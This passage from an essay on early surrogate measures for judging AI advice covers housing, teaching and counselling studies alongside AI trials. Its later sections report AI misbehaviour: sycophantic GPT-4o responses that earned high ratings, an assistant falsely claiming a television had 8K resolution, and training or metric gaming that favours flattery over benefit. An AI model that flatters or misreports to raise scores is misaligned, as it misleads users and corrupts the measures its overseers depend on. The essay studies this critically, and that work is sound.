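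About half of the families offered the restricted voucher used it. The $3,477 is the effect of the offer divided by the share who moved, the same calculation as for the coin toss in the first section. The offer itself raised the younger children's earnings by roughly half that amount.

The earlier researchers could not have found this gain however they analysed their data, because most of the children who would benefit were still at school and had no adult earnings. The available earnings data came from parents, who had already spent years in poor neighbourhoods, and from older children, who had less time to benefit from the move and may have suffered from the disruption.

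Early measures of other outcomes would not have helped much. An analyst who built a surrogate index from the parents' earnings and the children's test scores would have forecast an effect close to zero, because the voucher had changed neither. Those measures did not capture whatever the younger children gained from their new neighbourhoods.

Dividing a sample by age gives researchers more chances to find a difference by luck, so some caution is appropriate. But the gains were larger for children who moved younger, as one would expect if each additional year in a better neighbourhood helps. The age pattern also explains why the average across all families looked so disappointing.

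Early measures can therefore lead people to reject good advice as well as approve bad advice. When bad advice is approved, people keep following it, and someone may notice the results. But if a developer drops an assistant because its users earned less in their first year of retraining, nobody new receives its advice, and the developer has little reason to check on the former users five years later. Researchers found the gains from Moving to Opportunity only because tax records let them trace the children long after the programme had ended.

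To avoid this mistake, a developer has to decide in advance when the benefits should appear and for whom. For retraining, whether people pass their courses and whether employers hire graduates might be better early measures than income, but each would need its own evidence that it predicts later earnings.

### Good grades and popular professors

Universities often use students' ratings, which are easy to collect, to decide which lecturers to promote. But students usually choose their own courses and teachers, so it is hard to know whether a popular lecturer taught well or simply attracted good students.

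Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying students at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its compulsory courses. They used records of 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007, and focused on introductory calculus. Everyone taking the course in a given term followed the same syllabus and sat the same exam. Professors divided the marking by question, each marking the same question for every student, so a lenient marker couldn't raise the grades of their own class alone.

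All the students then had to take more advanced courses that relied on calculus, including several in engineering. Carrell and West could therefore measure each professor's effect on grades in both introductory calculus and the later courses. If students had been able to skip the later courses after a bad experience with calculus, the comparison would have been biased.

A professor one standard deviation better than average at raising grades in the introductory course raised them by about 0.05 standard deviations, and the equivalent effect on grades in later courses was about the same size. But professors who ranked high on one measure tended to rank low on the other. Carrell and West found a correlation of −0.68 between the two rankings.

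Professors whom students rated as more effective tended to produce better grades in introductory calculus (a rank correlation of 0.36) but worse grades in the later courses (−0.31). One professor ranked last for effects on later courses but sixth in the students' ratings and seventh for effects on introductory grades.

The evidence that the early measures are actively harmful is weaker than these correlations suggest. The statistical model behind the rankings also directly estimates how the two effects vary together. That estimate implies a correlation of only about −0.15, which isn't statistically significant. The rankings and the correlations with students' ratings both use estimates for individual professors that the model has smoothed to reduce noise, and such smoothing can exaggerate a correlation. The safer conclusion is that good introductory grades and ratings gave no useful indication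 of which professors helped students later.

That is still enough to disqualify them as surrogates. The study is especially relevant to choosing between versions of an assistant, because each professor is in effect a separate treatment with randomly assigned students. The correlation across professors is therefore a trial-level association, which can be absent or negative even if students who do well in calculus also tend to do well in engineering.

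Carrell and West can only speculate about the reason. The professors saw the exam before they taught the course, so some may have spent more time on what it would test. Associate and full professors produced lower grades than junior lecturers in the introductory course and higher grades in later courses. Both gaps were about 0.7 standard deviations of professors' effects. More experienced teachers may have covered more than the exam required and so given their students a deeper understanding. Students may also have picked up good or bad study habits.

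Students finishing introductory calculus knew how clear the lectures had been and what grade they expected, but not how they would have coped with aeronautical engineering if someone else had taught them calculus. Users who rate an AI assistant's advice straight after a conversation likewise don't know how they would have fared later with different advice.

### A counselling programme that its recipients liked

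In 1935, the physician Richard Clarke Cabot set up the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study to find out whether a friendly adult could keep boys in two working-class Massachusetts towns out of trouble. Psychologists matched 650 boys aged 5 to 13 into pairs on 142 characteristics, such as health, aggressiveness and home life. A coin toss then decided which boy in each pair would get a counsellor (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019, *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years*).

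The counsellors visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, encouraged them to attend church and summer camp, and gave advice and support to their families. The control group received no special services. The organisers had to drop some boys in 1942 because of wartime shortages, leaving 253 pairs. The programme ended in 1945.

Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. Joan McCord traced the men again in the 1970s, when most were in their forties. According to an account by NZ Skeptics, about two thirds of the treated men felt the programme had helped them, and most remembered their counsellors fondly. But McCord reported in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (1978) that the treated men had done worse than the control group on measures of crime, death, disease, occupational status and job satisfaction.

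Welsh and colleagues list the harms reported in McCord's two papers on this follow-up. The treated men were significantly more likely to have committed two or more crimes, to have symptoms of alcoholism or signs of mental illness, and to have high blood pressure or heart trouble. They had less prestigious occupations, and more of them had died before age 35.

Later researchers have questioned how firm these findings are. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Profile*, point out that McCord's 1978 analysis did not compare the matched pairs, for unknown reasons. It also lacked records for 26 men, and McCord did not discuss whether they differed from the rest. McCord (1981), in *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program*, had already dealt with much of this criticism by analysing matched pairs after finding more of the men. Only 12 were still missing, and she excluded their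 partners too, leaving 241 complete pairs.

The groups may also have differed from the start. Another researcher noticed small differences favouring the control boys on 19 of 20 characteristics. Such characteristics tend to go together, so a few unlucky coin tosses could have produced most of the differences. The surviving records are more mixed. More of the control boys lived with both parents (62.5% against 55.7%), but more also had an unemployed father (18.7% against 7.9%).

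The cut in 1942 could have introduced another bias. The organisers chose which treated boys to drop partly by how well each cooperated with his counsellor, and they dropped each boy's partner too. If they mostly dropped uncooperative boys, the treated boys who remained would have been unusually cooperative. That would have made the programme look better than it was, so this bias can't easily explain the harm.

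Welsh and colleagues returned to the study 72 years after the programme ended and found that 231 of the treated men and 215 of the control group had died. In the 235 pairs with complete information, the risk of having died was 1.05 times as high for the treated men (interval 0.99 to 1.11). For death before age 40, the ratio was 1.15 (interval 0.55 to 2.43). Neither difference was statistically significant, and Welsh and colleagues concluded that the harm to survival seen in middle age had not persisted.

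This is less reassuring than it appears, because nearly everyone in both groups had died. In the 235 pairs, 210 control men had died, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.12 even if every treated man had died. A more informative comparison, of how quickly the men died, found a death rate 18% higher in the treated group, with an interval from 2% lower to 41% higher. The data are therefore compatible with both no harm and a substantial shortening of life. Welsh and colleagues did not re-examine in this analysis whether the programme increased crime or alcoholism.

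The cause of the harm is also unsettled. Researchers have explored the possibility that troubled boys encourage each other's bad behaviour when a programme brings them together, as may have happened at the summer camps. If so, the camps did the damage and the friendly counsellor was harmless. The study does not show that kind advice is generally bad for people.

The evidence that the programme did any good is much weaker than the evidence of harm, since three follow-ups over 30 years failed to find the benefits its founder hoped for. The main evidence that it helped is the men's own opinion.

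The men had good reason to be grateful for years of outings and attention, and they may have been right that their counsellors were kind. But none of them could know how his life would have gone without a counsellor. McCord could estimate that for the group as a whole from the boys who were assigned by coin toss to go without one. Some men had also died before they could give an opinion. At least 48 participants across the two groups were dead by 1976.

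The men's testimony could have been accurate even if the programme did harm on average. Suppose two thirds of them gained one unit of benefit and one third lost three. Most would truthfully report that it had helped, but the average effect would be a loss of a third of a unit. A satisfaction score for an AI assistant has the same limitation when it counts how many people feel better off but doesn't measure how badly the others fared.

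## Short-term measures of AI advice and what they have shown

Developers can collect several early measures of an assistant's advice besides a satisfaction score. The table lists the main candidates in rough order of how long they take to collect, with the assistant that advises people on retraining as the example.

| Measure | Usual delay | What a developer would record |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Minutes | How good the user thought the advice was |
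| Stated intention | Minutes | Whether the user plans to enrol on a course |
| Grading | Hours or days | How good an expert or another AI model thinks the advice was |
| Reported following | Weeks | Whether the user says they acted on the advice |
| Mood and symptoms | Weeks or months | The user's well-being, anxiety or depression |
| Steps on record | Weeks or months | Enrolments, job applications or savings rates, taken from official or company records |
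| Forecast | Once early results are in | The effect on later earnings that informed people predict |

Luettgau and colleagues collected the first five measures in a single trial, so their data show how these measures relate to one another over a few weeks. The participants were broadly representative of British adults, and each answered 16 questions about their situation beforehand. The trial used nine versions of GPT-4o. Eight gave personal advice and covered every combination of three settings: minimal or extra safety instructions, general advice or specific actions, and access or no access to the participant's personal details. The ninth chatted about hobbies.

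Participants rated the conversation and stated their intentions right afterwards. They also filled in a set of questionnaires before the conversation, right after it, and two to three weeks later, and the researchers combined the answers into one well-being score. About 95% of participants completed the follow-up, with no sign that dropout differed between versions.

### Ratings after the conversation

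Users can judge straight away whether advice is clear, polite and relevant, and their ratings capture these qualities. But they also rate advice higher when it agrees with them.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested the effects of sycophantic responses, which flatter users or agree with them too readily. They ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives over eight rounds of chat. In the other two, people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a single response. The researchers randomly assigned each person a sycophantic response or a critical one.

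An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the ratings from two of the experiments. The table shows how much the sycophantic response raised or lowered these ratings on seven-point scales.

| Answer given straight afterwards | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
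| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the assistant again | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |

A developer who compared the sycophantic and critical versions by ratings or likely repeat use would have chosen the sycophantic one. The sycophantic version also made people surer of themselves and less willing to make amends. Users didn't seem to notice the bias, since they were about equally likely to describe either version as objective or fair.

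These experiments don't show that highly rated advice makes people's lives worse. The researchers asked about willingness to apologise, not whether anyone apologised or how the relationship fared. In the live chats, nobody independently judged who was at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The critical assistant was also biased, since the researchers instructed it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People might have rated a balanced assistant as highly as the sycophantic one. However, the sycophantic assistant endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

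Ratings from everyday use show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. An automated classifier flagged conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which they handed a moral judgement or a personal decision over to Claude. All three kinds of flagged conversation had a higher share of thumbs up than conversations overall.

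Some conversations contained signs that the harm had already happened. Ratings were still above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had let Claude make a moral judgement or script their actions. In the latter conversations, users often expressed regret. In a separate sample, some users had sent a message Claude had drafted, then returned to complain that "it wasn't me". Ratings can therefore reflect harm that a user has already noticed, but someone who starts a course on bad advice may not notice the harm until the third year.

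These comparisons are observational, so they are weaker evidence than the experiments. People who want reassurance may give a thumbs up to any sympathetic reply, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different one. The data also include only users who chose to leave feedback.

Average ratings also can't reveal rare harms. In a broader sample of 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of false beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000. Even if all of those users had switched from a thumbs up to a thumbs down, the overall approval rate would have fallen by less than 0.1 percentage points.

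Familiarity affects ratings too. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, 992 people discussed relationships with an AI model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had details from a survey, and a control version had neither. Ratings of the model's competence and usefulness rose by about 0.14 points per session, or 0.56 points between the first day and the fifth. The rise was about the same in all three groups.

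The topic changed daily, which may explain part of the rise. But a developer who compared a new version's first-day ratings with ratings from regular users of the old version could easily mistake the effect of familiarity for a difference in quality between the versions.

### Stated intentions

A user's intention to follow advice shows whether the advice changed their plans, which a rating of the advice does not. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, intention was by far the strongest predictor of who later reported following the advice. Once the researchers accounted for intention, ratings of the advice's concreteness, safety or value did not detectably improve the prediction. Ratings of surprise helped, since people were slightly more likely to report following advice they hadn't expected.

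An early measure can be a good predictor of whether people follow advice but a poor predictor of whether they benefit from it. Suppose the intention to follow advice has a correlation of 0.5 with following it, and following it has a correlation of 0.1 with later earnings. If intention is related to earnings only through following, its correlation with earnings is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. This is also an individual-level association, whereas a developer choosing between assistants needs to know the treatment effect of that choice on earnings.

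Evidence on personalisation conflicts between studies of whether people intend to follow AI advice and studies of whether they report following it. In *Tailored to you*, participants rated after each session how ready they were to accept and act on the model's suggestions. After the first session, people using a personalised version were less ready than the control group, by 0.34 points if it had memory and 0.39 if it had survey details. In the British trial, people were slightly more likely to report following the advice when the model had access to personal details.

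A developer who relied on first-day intentions might therefore have rejected a feature that made people more likely to follow the advice. We can't be sure, because the two studies used different assistants and asked different questions. The memory version also had no earlier conversations to draw on in the first session, so the gap then probably came from its instructions on how to personalise. Readiness rose over the five days in every group, and people with the survey version partly caught up.

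Intentions are least informative when a good adviser would leave the user undecided. A candid assistant might persuade someone to talk to three employers before choosing a course. That person would report no intention to enrol at the end of the conversation, and so would someone who had ignored the assistant.

### Grading by experts and models

An expert can check things a user can't, such as whether an occupation is shrinking or a medicine is safe. Another AI model can do the same for millions of conversations at little cost. But both grade advice using only the conversation, so their grades can't account for savings, debts or family pressures that the user never mentioned.

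Experts also disagree with one another. Luettgau and colleagues recruited clinicians, occupational coaches and family counsellors to grade advice from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 depending on the subject. A kappa of 0 means graders agree no more often than by chance, and 1 means they always agree.

An invented example shows how little agreement this is. Suppose two experts each label 10% of responses harmful, and their kappa is 0.2. They will give the same label to about 86% of responses, but most of those are responses both consider safe. Of every 100 responses that one expert labels harmful, the other will label only about 28 harmful.

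The researchers then trained a small AI model on the experts' grades. It distinguished safe from harmful advice with 96% accuracy, but this was an easier task than grading advice in general. The researchers had excluded the graders who agreed least with the others and the responses that graders disagreed about most. The 96% figure also leaves out responses in the middle of the scale. When the model chose among all five grades, its accuracy was 70%.

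During the trial, this model checked every response before participants saw it and replaced those it flagged as harmful. The researchers later reviewed the flagged responses and judged 0.09% of all responses to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these.

That is reassuring about obvious dangers, but a review of flagged responses can't find harmful ones that the model missed. The grades also can't be tested against outcomes, because the filter kept the advice with the worst grades from reaching anyone. And a safe response can still lead someone into a declining trade.

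Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, asked raters directly about long-term benefit. They took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. For each, they collected a top-rated comment, another highly rated comment, and responses from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Raters who did not know the sources scored the four responses and ranked them twice, once for overall effectiveness and once for likely long-term benefit.

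GPT-4o and GPT-5 both beat the best Reddit comments on overall effectiveness, and by a wider margin on long-term benefit. GPT-4o scored better than the newer GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy. The raters were people who give advice at work, such as teachers, human resources staff, fitness coaches and counsellors. Kumar and colleagues call them experts but acknowledge that the label may not strictly apply.

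These rankings are raters' opinions of the text, and nobody can find out whether they were right because the people who wrote the requests never received the AI responses. The raters may also have been responding to qualities such as structure and tone, which are easier to see than a benefit years away. In a second study, editing by an AI model improved both kinds of advice. Edited Reddit comments then ranked best overall, but edited GPT-4o responses ranked best for long-term benefit, so the ranking can depend on how the researcher words the question.

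The British trial also used GPT-4o, and people who received advice were no better off after two to three weeks than people who had chatted about hobbies. This is consistent with the good rankings, because advice can be better than a Reddit comment and still make little difference to the person who takes it. Also, few people seeking help with self-discipline have the same problem as someone with a failing marriage. But a developer with only the rankings would have had no warning of the null result.

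### Reported following

Advice is unlikely to do much good or harm unless people follow it. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 75.6% of people who had received personal advice said two to three weeks later that they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group.

A high following rate doesn't show that people weighed the advice carefully. They followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and even among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the suggestions. People who discussed health followed the advice more often than people who discussed careers (73.0% compared with 64.8%), perhaps because going for a walk is easier than changing jobs. If so, an assistant could raise its following rate by suggesting easier actions.

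Flattery might also make people more likely to follow AI advice. An automated grader scored each conversation for several kinds of sycophancy. The overall score wasn't clearly related to whether people followed the advice, but they were more likely to follow it when the conversation contained more flattery and more attempts to win their approval. This exploratory analysis was done after the trial, which had not randomly assigned flattery, so the result is only a reason to investigate further.

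Nobody checked whether people had done what they reported. Some may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

Confounding is the more serious problem. Followers improved more than non-followers whether the advice was personal or about hobbies. At follow-up, the researchers also asked participants whether the advice had made them feel better. Followers scored about one point higher than non-followers on a five-point scale, and the gap was almost identical for personal advice (1.00) and hobbies (0.98). Such a gap therefore appears even when the advice has nothing to do with anyone's problems. A developer who surveyed only its own users, with no hobby group for comparison, might well have concluded from the gap that its advice on personal problems worked.

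Average well-being was 0.11 higher among followers than non-followers. If acting on personal advice had caused the whole gap, the 16-percentage-point rise in followers that such advice produced should have raised average well-being by roughly 0.02 (0.16 × 0.11). The actual difference was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. The trial was therefore too small to show whether the extra following did any good.

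The same calculation gives a clearer result for personalisation. Access to personal details raised the rate of following advice by about 4 points, which would be expected to raise the well-being score by less than 0.005. But the score rose by 0.05, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.08. If that gain is real, most of it can't have come from more people following the advice. Perhaps the advice suited people better, or they felt better understood. Someone using only the rate of following would have picked the better version but predicted only about a tenth of its benefit.

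### Mood and symptoms

Well-being is closer to what people want from advice than any of the measures above. For someone who cares about life satisfaction after five years, life satisfaction after three weeks is an autosurrogate.

In the British trial, well-being just after the conversation was 0.09 lower among people who had received personal advice than in the hobby group (interval −0.15 to −0.03), but this gap had almost disappeared by the follow-up. Someone who has just discussed a failing marriage for 20 minutes may well feel worse than someone who has been talking about gardening, whatever the quality of the advice. Choosing an assistant by how people feel at the end of a conversation might therefore favor one that avoids difficult subjects.

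Averages can hide people who got much worse, so Luettgau and colleagues also counted them. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety, or had clearly worse symptoms at follow-up. The rates were similar with and without personal advice. But the hobby group had only about 250 people, so a rough 95% interval for the difference extends more than three percentage points either way, and the study could have missed an increase from 7% to 10%.

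The null result after two to three weeks is fairly precise, since the interval excludes an average gain of more than about 0.04, but it provides very little evidence about effects years later. Few people could have changed jobs within three weeks of the conversation, and nobody could have finished a long course. In the American housing experiment, the largest gains appeared only when young children had grown up, and long-term harms can take just as long to appear.

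Other kinds of AI support have had larger effects. For *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) recruited 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild psychological distress and gave a randomly chosen half free access to Mindsurf, an app with a chatbot, a mood diary and guided exercises. The app uses techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The table shows how much more the women with access improved than the control group, in standard deviations.

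| Outcome | After one month | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Anxiety | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| General well-being | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Stress | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Healthy habits and daily functioning | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The effects on depression and anxiety changed little between one month and six months, but the effect on stress fell by half. This is encouraging evidence for using symptoms as an early measure, though it covers only six months and one app.

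Several differences could explain why this trial found a benefit and the British one did not. The Mexican women were already distressed, they could use the app for months, and its makers had designed it to treat their symptoms. In addition, the Mexican control group had no access to the app during the six months, whereas the British control group also talked to a chatbot.

The women knew whether they had the app, which might have influenced their answers. To check, Angelucci and colleagues told a random subset of participants the study's main hypothesis. This did not make the estimated effects larger.

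### Steps on record

Records don't depend on what people remember or want a researcher to believe. A college can confirm that someone has enrolled, a pension provider knows their savings rate, and a job site may know how many applications they have sent. Records can also cover people who never reply to a survey.

*Tailored to you* shows that chat records can reveal changes that participants don't report. Participants who used the memory version did not report more intimate conversations than the control group did, but the number of personal details in their messages rose faster from day to day.

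Developers already have extensive records of how much people use their products. The Mexican trial tested whether use would have been a good surrogate. In the group offered the app, the share of women using it fell from 82% in the first week to 10% in week 26, while most of the mental health benefit remained. The heaviest users were not the women who benefited most.

Angelucci and colleagues also randomly assigned the women in that group to either three or six months of access. The longer access increased use by 39%, so a developer who judged the two offers by use would have preferred it, but it had no detectable effect on mental health. The researchers think the women had learned useful habits early on, such as breathing exercises and better sleep routines, and no longer needed the app. Good career advice might work the same way, since someone who gets a clear answer has no reason to come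 back.

Records of what people do in the rest of their lives are closer to the target outcome, but they can also mislead. Enrolment in a workplace pension after a year greatly overstated how much automatic enrolment raised long-run saving. In the Californian job programme, employment in the first three months reflected only a small part of the programme's effect over nine years. Records also rarely show whether a step was wise, since a count of enrolments doesn't distinguish a good course from a worthless one. If an assistant talks someone out of an expensive mistake, there may be no record at all.

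There is still little evidence on such steps for AI advice. None of these trials checked people's answers against data from employers, colleges or banks. In the Mexican trial, women with the app reported missing 0.08 fewer days of work a week and were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be working. Those outcomes are much closer to later earnings than mood is, and payroll records could confirm them. But the app was a treatment for distress, so the result doesn't show that career advice from an assistant gets people into work.

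### Forecasts of the target outcome

When the early measures disagree, someone has to decide how much each one matters. A developer could ask a panel of economists and careers advisers to use the three-month results to predict the effect on earnings after five years, and then use their average prediction as the surrogate.

This resembles a surrogate index, with human judgement in place of a regression. Forecasters can allow for things that no past data set contains, such as a new technology that is about to eliminate an occupation. They can also recognise that a fall in income is expected during the first year of a course. But a panel that sees only ratings and confidence scores may repeat the mistakes that those measures lead to.

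Angelucci and colleagues asked economists and mental health experts to predict the results of the Mexican trial, and 126 responded. On average, they predicted that access would improve mental health by 0.13 standard deviations after three weeks and 0.12 after eight. The measured effects at one and two months were about 0.30. Experts who were confident in their predictions came slightly closer at three weeks, predicting 0.18, but no closer at eight.

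The experts were much better at predicting how many people would use the app. They expected 33% of the women offered it to be using it after eight weeks, and 36% were. They mainly misjudged how much a given amount of use would help, which is also what a developer with plenty of usage data most needs to know.

These experts were predicting results only weeks ahead, so the test doesn't show how well people can forecast long-run effects from short-run ones. In the trial, someone who saw the one-month effect on mental health, about 0.30, and predicted that it would stay the same would have been close to the six-month result of 0.25. A panel would have to beat that simple rule to be worth consulting. The rule would fail badly for advice to retrain, where the early effect on earnings is negative even if the advice is good, so informed judgement could add most there.

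The experts' forecasts were too low, as were the surrogate indices that Bernard, Lee and Wang tested on nine long trials in poorer countries. Doubling every forecast to correct for this would be a mistake, because many of the treatments in those trials worked, and other treatments may not. In the British trial, for example, even a cautious prediction of a 0.1 rise in well-being from personal advice would have been too high.

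### Testing these measures against outcomes years later

None of these studies validates an early measure of AI advice against outcomes years later. The Mexican trial, which tested a mental health app, had the longest follow-up, at six months. The trial of advice on health, careers and relationships ended after two to three weeks. The studies of ratings and expert grading did not track what happened in people's lives.

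Such a test isn't possible yet for the current kind of chatbot if the outcome is measured at five years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so even people who asked it for career advice in its first month can't be followed up at five years until November 2027. Researchers could already have two or three years of data on some early users. To validate a surrogate with those data, they would also need answers that the users gave soon after the advice, and randomised groups that had received different advice or none.

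## What happens when an assistant is trained on the surrogate

An early measure that correctly predicted the long-term effects of past assistants can fail as a surrogate when a developer uses it to choose new versions or rewards a model for raising it during training. Picking the highest score favours candidates whose scores are misleadingly high, and training can raise the score in ways that no past assistant did.

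### Choosing the highest score

Imagine 100 candidate versions of an assistant. Their effects on the surrogate and on the target outcome are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 across candidates. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Under these assumptions:

average gain on target outcome = correlation × gain on surrogate = 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25

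The other half of the winner's lead comes from chance error and from anything else that raises the surrogate without helping people. The real gain is therefore smaller than forecast, but this is harmless, because the winner is still much better than a version picked at random and a developer who knows the correlation can halve the forecast.

Selecting an assistant by its surrogate score does harm if a few candidates score very highly for a bad reason. Suppose one version in 1,000 is very good at flattery and scores six standard deviations above average on the surrogate but one standard deviation below average on the target outcome. Including such versions in a validation study would lower the correlation between the two only from 0.50 to 0.49.

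| Candidates | Gain on surrogate, no flatterers | Gain on target, no flatterers | Chance that at least one is a flatterer | Gain on target, with flatterers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1% | 0.75 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 10% | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 63% | −0.04 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | almost 100% | −1.00 |

The same surrogate is useful for choosing among 100 versions of an assistant and harmful for choosing among 10,000, so a developer who knows only its correlation with the long-term outcome can't judge how far to trust it.

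*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the same kind of selection among a model's responses. A developer can have a model write N responses and keep the one that scores highest on a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. With a larger N, the kept response comes from further out in the tail of the scores. Training can search more widely still, because it repeatedly adjusts the model towards higher scores.

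### Raising the surrogate in new ways

Training can also produce behaviour that no past assistant showed, and the old data then contain no warning of it. Athey and colleagues describe a similar case, a clickbait advertisement that gets clicks without the interest that used to lead people to buy. They compare this to "teaching to the test", where scores rise without the long-run benefit that usually comes with them.

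A participant in the workshop reported by Sigerson and colleagues called this "metric gaming". A company might find that past changes which raised activity on day 7 also raised it on day 60, presumably because people liked the product more. It could then send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise activity on day 7, but not for the reason that had made that activity a good predictor. An assistant could do something similar by congratulating users on their progress the day before a three-month survey.

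These changes violate the comparability assumption and may also push the surrogate outside the range of past data. Platforms usually end experiments early when the effects are very large, so long experiments mostly record modest effects. Those effects are a poor guide to a version of the assistant that raises confidence five times as much.

A surrogate that perfectly predicted the target outcome across past assistants can fail when a new assistant is trained on it. As an invented example, suppose ratings equal the accuracy of the advice plus the amount of flattery, while the target outcome equals accuracy minus half the flattery. If past assistants differed only in accuracy, ratings ranked them perfectly, with a trial-level R² of 1. But if the same amount of training can add either one unit of accuracy or three units of flattery, training that rewards ratings will favour flattery, which raises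 ratings by 3 and lowers the target outcome by 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that this problem is very general. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their result. If a system's behaviour can vary continuously, any two reward measures that aren't constant either rank all behaviours identically or rank some pair in opposite orders. In that case, for any imperfect surrogate, some change in behaviour improves the surrogate and worsens the target outcome. For a finite list of behaviours, some imperfect measures never reverse a pair (given a minor technical condition), but a developer's surrogate may not be one of them. The theorem doesn't show how harmful the reversals are, or whether training will reach them.

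### OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI has published two accounts of an update that went wrong, apparently in this way. The fuller one is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes responses more likely if they score well on a weighted set of reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings informative because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

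The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared data sets, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI released the version anyway, based on the users' reactions, and later called that decision wrong.

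OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

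The A/B tests were a poor check because thumbs ratings were among their main measures. If training had taught the model to earn a thumbs-up by agreeing with people, the extra agreement would have looked like an improvement in the tests. The testers' impressions, which didn't come from a signal used in training, turned out to be better evidence.

The accounts don't prove that the ratings caused the problem. OpenAI gave no figures and had changed several things at once. It also withdrew the update within days, so the case provides no evidence about long-term effects on users.

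In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That might help, because someone who has acted on bad advice may rate it lower a month later. But later satisfaction is still a surrogate, and the men in the Cambridge-Somerville study remained fond of their counsellors for 30 years.

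In its second account, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and treat problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers.

### Showing evaluators simulated consequences

Another approach is to ask for feedback after the evaluator has seen what the advice led to. Real consequences take too long, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had an AI model simulate them. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, works as follows:

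1. A real or simulated user consults the assistant.
2. The user makes a decision based on the conversation.
3. An AI model, which they call the world model, simulates the outcome of that decision.
4. An evaluator compares two such conversations, knowing how each turned out.
5. Standard training methods make the preferred kind of response more likely.

Without step 3, the evaluator has to guess how things will turn out, and an assistant can make that guess more favorable by exaggerating. The simulated outcome depends on what the user decides, not on how attractive the assistant made the option sound.

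Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant can see which of three products have it. The customer's true utility is −1 for buying a product without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. For buying a product with the feature, it is the lowest price of any product that has the feature divided by the price paid. Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, played the customer, the evaluator and the world model. The assistant was the much smaller Llama-2-7B, trained on 10,000 comparisons.

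The table shows the results for two training methods, with ratings rescaled from −1 to 1. DPO trains the assistant directly on a fixed set of comparisons. PPO first fits a reward model to the comparisons, then repeatedly adjusts the assistant to score higher on it.

| Training method | Feedback | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
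| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the assistant was trained on immediate feedback, customers gave it close to the maximum rating but typically bought the wrong thing. In one conversation, it claimed that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, though the product information didn't specify the resolution. After hindsight training, it recommended a $1,438 television that did have 8K. Training on immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility in simulations of restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

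Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use assistants based on Llama-3-8B, trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the assistant after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

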